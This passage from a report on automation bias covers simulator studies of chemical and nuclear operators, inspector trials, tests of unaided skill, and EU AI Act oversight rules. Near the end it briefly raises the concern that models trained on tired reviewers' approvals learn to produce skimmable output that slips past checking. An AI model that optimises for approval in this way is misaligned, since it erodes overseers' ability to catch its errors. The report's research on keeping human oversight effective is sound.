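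The papers are inconsistent about situation awareness. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of a paper described at the start of this report, states in its abstract that the system increased situation awareness. Its introduction warns that the system could reduce situation awareness and encourage over-reliance. Scores from questions asked during the upsets support the warning.

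Other participants relied on the suggestion box too little. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) covers observations of all 92 participants, in four groups with different alarms and procedures. Many of those who had the suggestion box preferred the written procedures on the same screen, and some turned to the box only when they were short of time. When the box and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants tended to stop using the box, although its advice was sound. Several did not notice its suggestions straight away.

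Differences in set-up may explain why students in Berlin followed a wrong diagnosis while students in Turin ignored correct advice. The Berlin aid had been right many times before it misidentified a fault. The Turin students, in the formaldehyde plant, had a familiar alternative beside the suggestion box and met only three upsets, too few to build much trust. An operator who has used such a system for a year would probably be more like the Berlin students in this respect.

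None of these papers reports a test of wrong advice. The closest case was the failed temperature controller, where the system first recommended switching to manual control and changing a setting, which could not solve the problem. It then recommended calling the supervisor, so participants did not have to work out for themselves that the first recommendation had failed.

### Nuclear crews beyond their procedures

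Experiments with licensed nuclear operators are rarer, since the operators are few and a realistic simulator is expensive. In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) re-analysed recordings of five crews, each with three to five members, that had worked through two emergencies at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, in 2014. The crews had no advisory system, but in an emergency they rely on written procedures for what to look for and what to do. In these scenarios, following the procedures was not enough.

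In one emergency, a small leak began in one of the plant's three steam generators, followed by a much larger rupture in another. A steam generator transfers heat from radioactive reactor water to clean water through many tubes, and a broken tube lets radioactive water into the clean water. The crew had to isolate both damaged generators to avoid releasing radioactive material into the air. But the rupture hid the leak, because the crew could attribute the leaking generator's radiation readings to "shine", or radiation from the ruptured generator nearby.

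Two of the five crews discovered that both generators were damaged. One crew kept looking for alternatives, asked for a sample from the generator with the smaller leak and made sure it got the result. Its members spoke of a "ruptured steam generator or generators" when other crews were already using the singular. The other successful crew learned of the smaller leak when a field operator, played by a member of the research team, called to report it.

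Two more crews had sent someone to take samples but never followed up. In the last crew, the reactor operator and the technical adviser suggested several times that they test for a second leak. Their supervisor believed there was only one damaged generator, and the crew dropped the idea.

The other emergency involved several leaks of cooling water. The procedures did not require crews to find them, and two crews did not try. Crews that searched got through the procedures about as quickly as those that did not, so saving time was not a good reason to skip the search. But searching did not guarantee a good result. The crew that had done best with the steam generators also searched for the leaks, but an expert gave it only 2.5 out of 5 overall, largely because it handled the cooling badly.

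The crews' behaviour resembles an omission error, except that they relied on a procedure instead of a model. When the procedure did not direct them to a problem, several crews stopped looking. These were licensed operators working in teams, so the result gives reason to doubt that experience and colleagues are enough protection.

The study is limited evidence about automation bias, however. No crew worked without procedures, so it can't show that the procedures caused the narrow search. The simulated plant also differed from the crews' own, and the researchers searched the recordings for signs of particular biases, which makes such signs easier to find.

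### More automation without the expected costs

Laboratory research predicts that the more of a task automation performs, the better people do while it works and the worse they do when it fails. Some researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack" effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch, Manzey and others found this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they did not find the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. They questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work.

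Christopher Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and a colleague replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation it used, how it measured situation awareness and its lack of a measure of routine performance. They also thought it might have been too small to detect the effect, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the prediction. They were defending an effect they had helped to establish, but several of their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

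The objection about sample size is plausible because crews differ greatly. In the Halden scores for the steam generator emergency, the five crews' averages ranged from 2.7 to 4.7 out of 5. With that much variation, the averages of two sets of five crews would have to differ by about one point to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a harmful effect of half a point could easily go undetected.

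Expertise is another possible explanation. A licensed operator knows the plant in detail and has years of practice, while the Berlin students had a few hours of practice. An operator who already expects a certain pressure can take over more easily when automation stops. Expertise probably accounts for some of the difference, but the experienced pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning show that it doesn't reliably protect against every kind of failure.

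Working in a crew may help too, since one operator can watch the plant while another deals with the automation. But in the experiments with student pairs described earlier, having a partner made no significant difference, and at Halden one supervisor's view prevailed over that of two colleagues who were right.

The conflict is also narrower than it looks. Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether more automation makes failures more harmful. In the laboratory, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias among their students regardless of how much the aid did. Licensed operators might likewise perform equally well with more or less automation and still accept a wrong diagnosis in both conditions.

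The nuclear result is therefore a good reason not to apply percentages from student experiments to licensed crews, but it is much weaker evidence that such crews would catch wrong advice, because the Halden crews had no advisory system. The chemical plant experiments involved neither wrong advice nor licensed operators.

### Reviewing nuclear safety documents

Nuclear engineers may first encounter AI recommendations when reviewing safety documents. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, considers systems that summarise these documents, check them against requirements or flag anomalies. Such a review can take months, so the reviewer has time to think and several colleagues may examine the same question. But the documents are long, and a reviewer who has seen the system work well for a year may come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong.

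Stein's abstract refers to evidence of automation bias from "nuclear contexts", but the cases described in detail come from medicine, aviation and missile defence. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited because few organisations use AI for it on a large scale. Stein's argument is a reasonable forecast based on other fields. Nuclear review is slower than work in a cockpit, which could make the bias weaker or stronger.

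### An automated aid for sizing flaws

Industrial inspectors often work from stored data rather than live alarms. In non-destructive testing, they look for flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or electric currents. Bertović (2016, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*) became interested in automated aids after one inspection method received a lower risk rating in a risk assessment because people believed its software was reliable. She wanted to know what inspectors would do if the software was unreliable.

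She gave 70 trainee inspectors images of seven welds containing 36 real flaws, along with reports that supposedly came from such software. The trainees had to check that the reports listed every flaw and gave the right sizes. Bertović had planted seven errors. Two trainees had apparently misunderstood the task, and she excluded them. The other 68 accepted more than half of the errors on average:

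| Type of error | Number planted | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw missing from the report | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |
| Total | 7 | 3.79 |

That is a catch rate of about 46%, and every trainee accepted at least one error. The dissertation describes the share accepted as "almost half", but the averages add up to 54%. Bertović had no group working without the reports, so her results show how well the trainees checked the software but not how much of their error it caused. They may have overlooked some of the three missing flaws anyway.

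Screen recordings from 44 trainees show that many skipped steps in the inspection procedure. Only 57% zoomed in on every flaw, and 39% measured every one. Those who overlooked two or three of the missing flaws zoomed in much less often than those who overlooked one or none.

The trainees also rejected correct information. About 71% of them got at least one size wrong where the software had it right. Their review of the software's reports raised the share of all flaws reported from 91% to 94%, but lowered the share of reported flaws with the right size from 94% to 86%.

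Bertović suspects that many of the wrong sizes came from misapplying the measuring rule or entering a number in the wrong part of a spreadsheet, so not all of these errors should be read as distrust of the software. Trainees who accepted more of the software's errors were no less likely to replace its correct answers with wrong ones, which also suggests that the two problems had different causes. If so, telling the trainees to trust the software less could have led them to measure more flaws and get more of them wrong.

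Half of the trainees had read that the software was "almost always correct" and half that it was "not always correct", but this made no difference to how they rated it afterwards. The two wordings were quite similar, and the software made its first error early, at the second, fourth or tenth flaw. Trainees who noticed an error early went on to accept an average of 2.9 errors out of seven, compared with 4.1 for the others. Careful trainees would both notice errors sooner and accept fewer of them, so the early discovery may not have caused the whole difference. But the result fits the Berlin finding that experiencing a failure affects people more than being warned about one.

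### Checking a colleague's report

Bertović also studied what happens when one inspector checks another. Psychologists have often found that people make less effort when they share responsibility for a result, an effect called social loafing. She expected inspectors to work less carefully if they knew someone would check their work, and checkers to relax if they believed the first inspector was highly experienced.

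Neither prediction came true. People who expected a second inspector to check their results found and measured flaws about as well as when they worked alone. But the same people did both tasks, so some may have recognised the images or worked the same way twice.

To test the other prediction, 55 people, mostly trainees, checked a report that supposedly came from a colleague. Those who read that the colleague had many years' experience did no worse than those who knew nothing about the colleague. Both groups found more of the flaws than the report had and removed most of its false alarms, but they made as many sizing errors as the report did.

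The colleague's poor work probably explains the result. The report contained 13 errors, and most checkers rated their own performance higher than the colleague's. Psychologists have found that people sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner, especially when they care about the task. A report with one error might have produced the relaxed checking that Bertović expected. The experiment shows that checkers can respond well to obviously poor work, but it doesn't test whether they stay alert when the work is nearly always good.

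Bertović meant to plant only nine errors. The other four were already in the list of flaws that an industrial client had supplied as the correct answers. She found them only when she compared the list with the output of a measuring program, and she would have had to cut the material open to be certain.

Being observed can also change how inspectors work. Bertović describes an earlier study in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that normally takes them far less time, because they feared their superiors would judge the results. Once the researchers assured them the results were anonymous, they worked much as usual. An experiment in which inspectors feel watched could therefore make their everyday checking look better than it is.

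### Rare flaws and little feedback

Most parts that inspectors examine have no serious flaw, so inspectors get few chances to learn from their mistakes. Suppose an inspector examines 2,000 welds a year and four have dangerous cracks. Even if the plant cut open every weld at the end of the year, an inspector who catches only 70% of such cracks would have about a one in four chance of having missed none.

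Errors by an advisory system would be rarer still. If the system misses 5% of cracks, this inspector will come across a crack that it missed about once every five years, too rarely to learn what such errors look like.

Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, argue that a lack of feedback helps explain why inspectors don't necessarily become more reliable with experience. Nuclear inspectors take qualification tests on samples with known flaws, but they get only limited, pass-or-fail feedback. Following a fixed procedure doesn't help them improve either if nobody tells them which cracks they missed.

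To test whether feedback helps, Virkkunen and colleagues made ultrasonic recordings of a welded steel tube with three real cracks. They separated out the crack signals, changed their strength to imitate cracks of other sizes, and put them back in different places, which gave them many images with known answers. Nine inspectors on an advanced training course used the images. Each full exercise had 150 images, many without a crack. About half of the inspectors saw their hits, misses and false alarms after each image, and the rest got no such feedback.

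The researchers estimated how large a crack had to be for an inspector to find it reliably. Inspectors who received feedback generally learned to find smaller cracks, but one did not improve on this measure because they kept missing some of the larger cracks. The researchers left out one of the nine inspectors, who had marked 1,290 false alarms.

This trial is too small to show how much feedback helps. The four inspectors with feedback also completed three or four full exercises each, while the four without it completed one or two, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The trial does show that researchers can create many realistic cases with known answers, even when real flaws are rare.

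### No long-term measurements in working plants

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the unaided performance of plant operators or industrial inspectors before an advisory system arrived and again after years of use. The colonoscopy studies made a similar comparison over months or a few years. Of the plant studies described here, the simulator experiments lasted hours, and Zuboff's interviews took place in working mills but did not include performance tests.

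In the talk *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, Bertović (2025) listed skill degradation, trust and responsibility among the challenges of bringing AI into inspection. The concern about skills is an informed one, but it is not a measurement of how many flaws inspectors find on their own after several years of using an aid.

Qualification tests may come closest to providing the missing data. Virkkunen and colleagues write that nuclear inspectors often fail when they retake these tests, and take this as evidence that performance changes after qualification. They give no figures, and inspectors who meet few flaws and get little feedback could get worse even without an advisory system. Separating the effect of automation from that of limited practice and feedback would require comparing inspectors' results over time according to how much they had relied on automated analysis between tests.

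## How independent judgement can be tested and kept

To find out whether specialists can still judge a case alone, an employer has to test them on cases whose answers it already knows. Their rate of agreement with the model doesn't show this, and neither do good results with the model switched on. The pipe factory from the earlier example could hide the model's verdicts on a set of welds to measure how well its inspectors do unaided. It could also plant wrong verdicts among the real ones to measure how often the inspectors catch them. An inspector who does well with the verdicts hidden but accepts the planted errors still has the skill and isn't using it when a verdict is shown, so more practice may not help.

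### Scoring people with and without the model

Suppose the factory shows its inspectors X-ray images of 200 welds without the model's verdicts. It has already cut the welds open and found that half were defective. The images must be new to the inspectors, who might otherwise remember them. Gan and Gan add that the cases should resemble those people would face if the model failed. If the model is most likely to fail after a change of steel, a test on the familiar steel will overstate how well the inspectors would cope.

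As with the catch rate, the factory has to count false alarms as well as misses. Signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people tell two kinds of case apart, combines the two in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of defective welds that the inspector rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound welds they reject. The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. Inspectors who can't tell defective welds from sound ones reject both at the same rate and score 0.

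In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation's staff detect 50.0% of errors without their automated checker and 91.1% with it, with false alarms on 5% of correct items both times:

without the checker: d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

with the checker: d′ = 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993

The index d′ separates ability from caution. If the same people became more suspicious and wrongly flagged 20% of correct items, they would detect 78.9% of errors without the checker, but their d′ would still be 1.645. A manager who looked only at the detection rate would think they had become more skilled.

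Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If the people and the checker have independent evidence and the people make full use of both, the squares of their separate scores add up to the square of their joint score:

| Who judges the cases | Errors detected at 5% false alarms | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.500 | 6.25 |
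| People with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

People who simply passed on the checker's verdicts would score 2.5, the same as the checker alone, however skilled they were without it. A joint score below 2.993 therefore suggests that people are deferring too much, or that they and the checker make some of the same mistakes. Some shortfall is normal if the checker gives only a pass or a fail, because that carries less information than a graded score. Repeating the checker's own test on recent work can also reveal that the checker has become less accurate.

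### Planting errors in ordinary work

Measuring the catch rate takes a long time when the model is good, because it makes few errors. The factory has to verify about 2,000 welds to find 100 errors if the model is wrong on 5% of them, or about 20,000 if it is wrong on 0.5%. The factory can avoid this wait by seeding errors. It takes a weld whose condition it has already verified, shows the inspector the wrong verdict beside the image, and records whether the inspector corrects it.

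Mitchell and colleagues call such planted items "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained. Software developers similarly plant faults in a program to check whether their tests detect them.

A seeded error has to resemble the model's real errors. Labelling an obviously cracked pipe "sound" tests little more than whether the inspector is paying attention. Seeded errors should also be rare, since inspectors who find one wrong verdict in five will check harder than they normally do. The factory needs a reliable way to keep pipes from shipping because of a seeded false verdict. In the formaldehyde plant, seeding a wrong valve setting during a real upset would be far too dangerous, so the test should be run in a simulator.

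Even a well-designed test measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It also depends on a correct answer key, and Bertović found four unplanned errors in hers.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people treat it as a target. For example, inspectors whose bonuses depended on catching seeded errors might learn to recognise the seeds. Signals that are easier to collect, such as shorter review times or fewer disagreements, raise the same concerns and are harder to interpret. Either could mean that inspectors have become careless or that the model has improved, whereas a missed seeded error is a definite failure.

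### How many cases a test needs

With 100 defective and 100 sound welds, the estimate of d′ in Gan and Gan's example has a standard error of about 0.25. If the inspectors score 1.645, their true d′ could be from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they might detect as few as 31% of defects or as many as 69%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the sound welds. A hundred of them produce only about five false alarms, so a chance difference of two changes the score considerably. With 400 sound welds, the standard error falls to 0.16 and the range narrows to about 38–62%. Sound welds are also easier to find than defective ones.

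A test of this size can show that inspectors fall far short of a target. To detect 90% of defects, they would need a d′ of 2.926, well outside the range. But the test can't show whether they are slowly getting worse. In the same example, one period's loss of skill would lower detection from 50% to about 45%, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation. To detect a slow decline, the factory could pool the results of many inspectors or compare tests several years apart. Pooling helps less if everyone sees the same images, because an unusually easy set would raise every score.

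### How much skill to hold in reserve

A passing score today doesn't guarantee that skill will stay high enough throughout an outage. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an organisation that needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and can start training only when the checker fails. The training takes effect four periods later, so the organisation has to handle the current period and the next three with the skill it already has.

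If it starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of the four periods, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

In general, the starting skill level must be at least K / q^(L−1), where K is the required level, q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

These levels measure the part of d′² that comes from trained skill, so raising them by 37% doesn't raise detection by the same percentage. Suppose the factory wants its inspectors to detect at least half of all defects throughout the outage, with false alarms on 5% of sound welds and the same small contribution from untrained judgement as in Gan and Gan's example. By this calculation, they must be able to detect about 60% of defects when the outage begins.

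The factory needs a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to qualify, if outside inspectors can arrive sooner, or if unaided work during the outage keeps people in practice. It needs a larger one if managers take two periods to notice that the model has failed. The 10% loss is an assumption, so a factory would have to estimate its own figure from repeated tests.

### Recording a judgement first

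Specialists can preserve an independent judgement most directly by recording it before they see the model's output. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, and it prevents the recommendation from anchoring the first judgement. They also suggest letting people decide whether and when to see the output.

Procedures of this kind have some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a case instead of accepting the advice straight away, can reduce over-reliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same work as initial evidence that people may like systems that use these functions less.

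Specialists may abandon a judgement even after writing it down. In the trial with causal-inference practitioners, those who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But if the software stores the first answer, the factory can tell a switch from agreement and later find out whether the switch was a mistake.

The factory can also use disagreements to decide which welds to test further. In the earlier example, the model and an inspector working alone would disagree on 110 of 1,000 welds. After a definitive test of those 110, the only welds still misjudged would be the 20 on which both were wrong. Final accuracy would be 98.0%, compared with 96.1% for the reviewer who sees the model's verdict from the start.

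The procedure's main drawback is the time it takes. At three minutes per image, unaided readings of 1,000 welds take 50 hours, not counting the further tests. If the software hid the model's verdict on a random tenth of the welds until the inspector had entered their own, the unaided readings would take five hours. That would be enough to monitor the inspectors and give them some practice, but it would catch far fewer of the model's errors. An operator facing a falling tank pressure may not have even three minutes, so a plant might use the procedure only for slower decisions and simulator exercises.

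### Practice without the model

Mitchell and colleagues propose that specialists regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between aided and unaided versions of it. There is better evidence that practice matters than there is on how much is enough. Among airline pilots, recent flying predicted precision better than total experience did. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that, in medical education, simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. However, a simulator may not reproduce the full range of cases that people meet at work.

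Inspectors can practise by reading old images with known answers, or by reading new ones alone and comparing their verdict with the model's before anyone makes the final decision. Neither exercise requires shipping pipes on an unaided verdict, which would be less accurate than the usual process. The old images also give inspectors prompt feedback on what they missed, which they rarely get in ordinary work.

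Two American industries already have rules on recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, licensed reactor operators keep their active status only if they perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they resume. All licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise handling specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. The airline rule described earlier is simpler and requires three take-offs and landings in 90 days, all in the same aircraft type.

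The reactor rules are the better model for advisory systems because they require both regular work and a test. But 56 or 60 hours on shift show only that an operator was doing the job. If a plant introduced an advisory system, an operator could spend all of those hours following its recommendations. The annual test would reveal a loss of unaided skill only if the examiners turned the system off.

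Gan and Gan suggest adapting the three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people need to detect rather than on hours. The design is sensible, but they have not tested it.

### Exposure to failures

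Letting people experience a model's failures works better than telling them that failures are possible. Stein draws the same conclusion from aviation training but adds that exposure does not eliminate the bias. This may be because practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. In the Berlin experiments, students who had practised with faults the system did not report were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Training should therefore include both missed problems and wrong advice, ideally several kinds of each.

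Such training takes fairly little extra work in a factory that already uses seeded errors, because the factory only has to tell inspectors afterwards which errors they missed. But inspectors who see many staged failures may start rejecting the model's correct verdicts, which is another reason to count false alarms. The Berlin group trained and tested its students within a short time, so the results don't show how often an operator would need a refresher.

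### A second method

A second method can expose the model's errors even when the specialist suspects nothing. The factory could examine a random sample of welds with ultrasound, and the chemical plant could keep sending product samples to a laboratory with its own calibration standards. The logical case for this remedy is strong because it doesn't rely on anyone resisting the model's influence. Its value depends on whether the second method is independent. Gan and Gan give an example of a lack of independence, in which a reviewer and a second model both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

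Adding a second person is less reliable, as the experiments with student pairs showed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval. That removes one motive for approving errors, but an impartial inspector who sees only the model's output still has nothing to compare it with.

The main drawback of random sampling is expense. If an ultrasound examination costs as much as ten X-ray readings, examining a tenth of the welds by ultrasound doubles the inspection budget. Sampling is a good way to detect a drop in the model's accuracy, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

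### Evidence or alternatives instead of one answer

The suggestion box could show the pressure trend or two possible diagnoses before offering a valve setting. Mitchell and colleagues propose offering several options at important steps, and Stein recommends making outputs traceable to the underlying evidence.

A model's explanation does not replace that evidence. Stein describes a study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with the help of AI. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

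Raw evidence is more promising, because a specialist can use it to reach a different answer. But the Berlin students showed automation bias even when the aid only diagnosed the fault and let them choose the action, so withholding the recommended action may not be enough. A list of alternatives can also mislead if the right one is missing. The operator also loses some of the speed that made the suggestion box useful, which matters more during an upset than in a months-long document review.

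### How the model itself could behave

Modern AI models can hold a conversation, so they could carry out some of these procedures themselves. A model could state how uncertain it is, give the best case against its own recommendation, or ask for the specialist's reading before giving its own.

A model's stated uncertainty is useful if it is accurate. Suppose the weld model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 welds and marks 200 of its verdicts as doubtful. If 42 of the 50 errors are among those 200, inspectors can spend most of their time on the welds where most of the errors are. But they may stop checking the other 800, and after a change of steel the model may make errors that it doesn't mark as doubtful. The experiment by Cohen and colleagues, described earlier, is only weak evidence that stated uncertainty helps people more than an explanation does.

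If a model also argues against its own conclusion, the opposing case could prompt a specialist to look for evidence they would otherwise have ignored. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions with a similar purpose, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" But the opposing case comes from the same model, so it can't serve as an independent check. If the model has misread an X-ray, its arguments for and against the diagnosis may both contain the misreading.

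Asking specialists for their reading before showing them the model's answer is a form of pre-commitment and has the same benefits and limits. In the causal-inference trial, the agent usually answered first. The trial did not include a comparison agent that asked for the specialist's reading first, so it can't show how much asking would have helped.

AI companies have so far left much of the checking to users. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn users that their chatbots can make mistakes and that important information should be checked. Such a warning does little for an operator who has no time to check or nothing to check against. Mitchell and colleagues describe Anthropic's guidance on agents as emphasising user control, with the person giving input at the start and the agent asking for attention later. They argue that such guidance recognises the need for careful design but overlooks what people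 need to oversee an agent well.

Training could also make automation bias worse. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings and approvals, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues worry that models would then learn to produce more output of this kind, and that reviewers would check even less. They want developers to compare approvals with an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the model. Reviewers' success at catching seeded errors could serve as that measure.

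### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation;
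- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard or override it, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and notify the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

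Neither article requires an employer to measure unaided performance or catch rates. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. The results from the Berlin students who had received only a warning suggest that awareness is also a weak remedy. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier that adds an override button still can't control how many alarms an operator handles in an hour.

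As of December 2026, neither article applies. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

Suppliers and users of AI systems already have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which includes awareness of the risks. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment weakened this duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure sufficient literacy, but now they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

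Only some industrial advisory systems will count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists safety components of critical infrastructure and of products among the high-risk uses. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, excludes AI used solely for quality control or performance optimisation unrelated to safety, but still treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that grades the finish of a pipe would therefore not be a safety component, but one that checks a high-pressure gas pipe for cracks might be.

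### Leaving the decision to the model

Some decisions may be better without a specialist's approval. The reviewer in the weld example lowers accuracy once the model is right more than 96.8% of the time. An employer could spend heavily on practice and testing and still have specialists who worsen the results of a very good model. Gan and Gan accept this and write that their model provides "no general justification for maximizing the human share of work".

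Mitchell and colleagues consider a stronger version of the objection, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that the objection relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that systems flexible enough to serve many people will always fail sometimes. That is a good reason to want a safeguard, but it doesn't follow that the safeguard should be a person who approves each output.

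The alternative has to catch the same errors in time. For example, the formaldehyde plant could fit the methanol tank with a mechanical valve that admits nitrogen from a separate supply whenever the pressure drops too low. The valve would respond directly to the pressure, so it could protect the tank from a wrong recommendation, a broken controller or an inattentive operator. The pipe factory could pressure-test every pipe before shipping and let the model pass welds by itself, provided the test reveals the defects that matter.

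Organisations can also prepare to work more cautiously when the model is unavailable. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the strongest checker could raise its detection rate at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%, without extra training, by accepting false alarms on 20% of correct items instead of 5%. A factory with 950 sound welds would then hold back about 190 of them instead of 48. The factory could also stop shipping until the model works again, and its inspectors would then need little or no reserve of skill.

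Pilots can't stop in mid-air, and chemical plant operators may not be able to shut down safely at short notice, so both need unaided skill for as long as they might have to take over. A factory that leaves routine verdicts to the model still needs someone who can investigate when the pressure test results conflict with the model's verdicts. It could keep a small group of inspectors in regular practice for that work, instead of asking every inspector to approve verdicts they can't improve.
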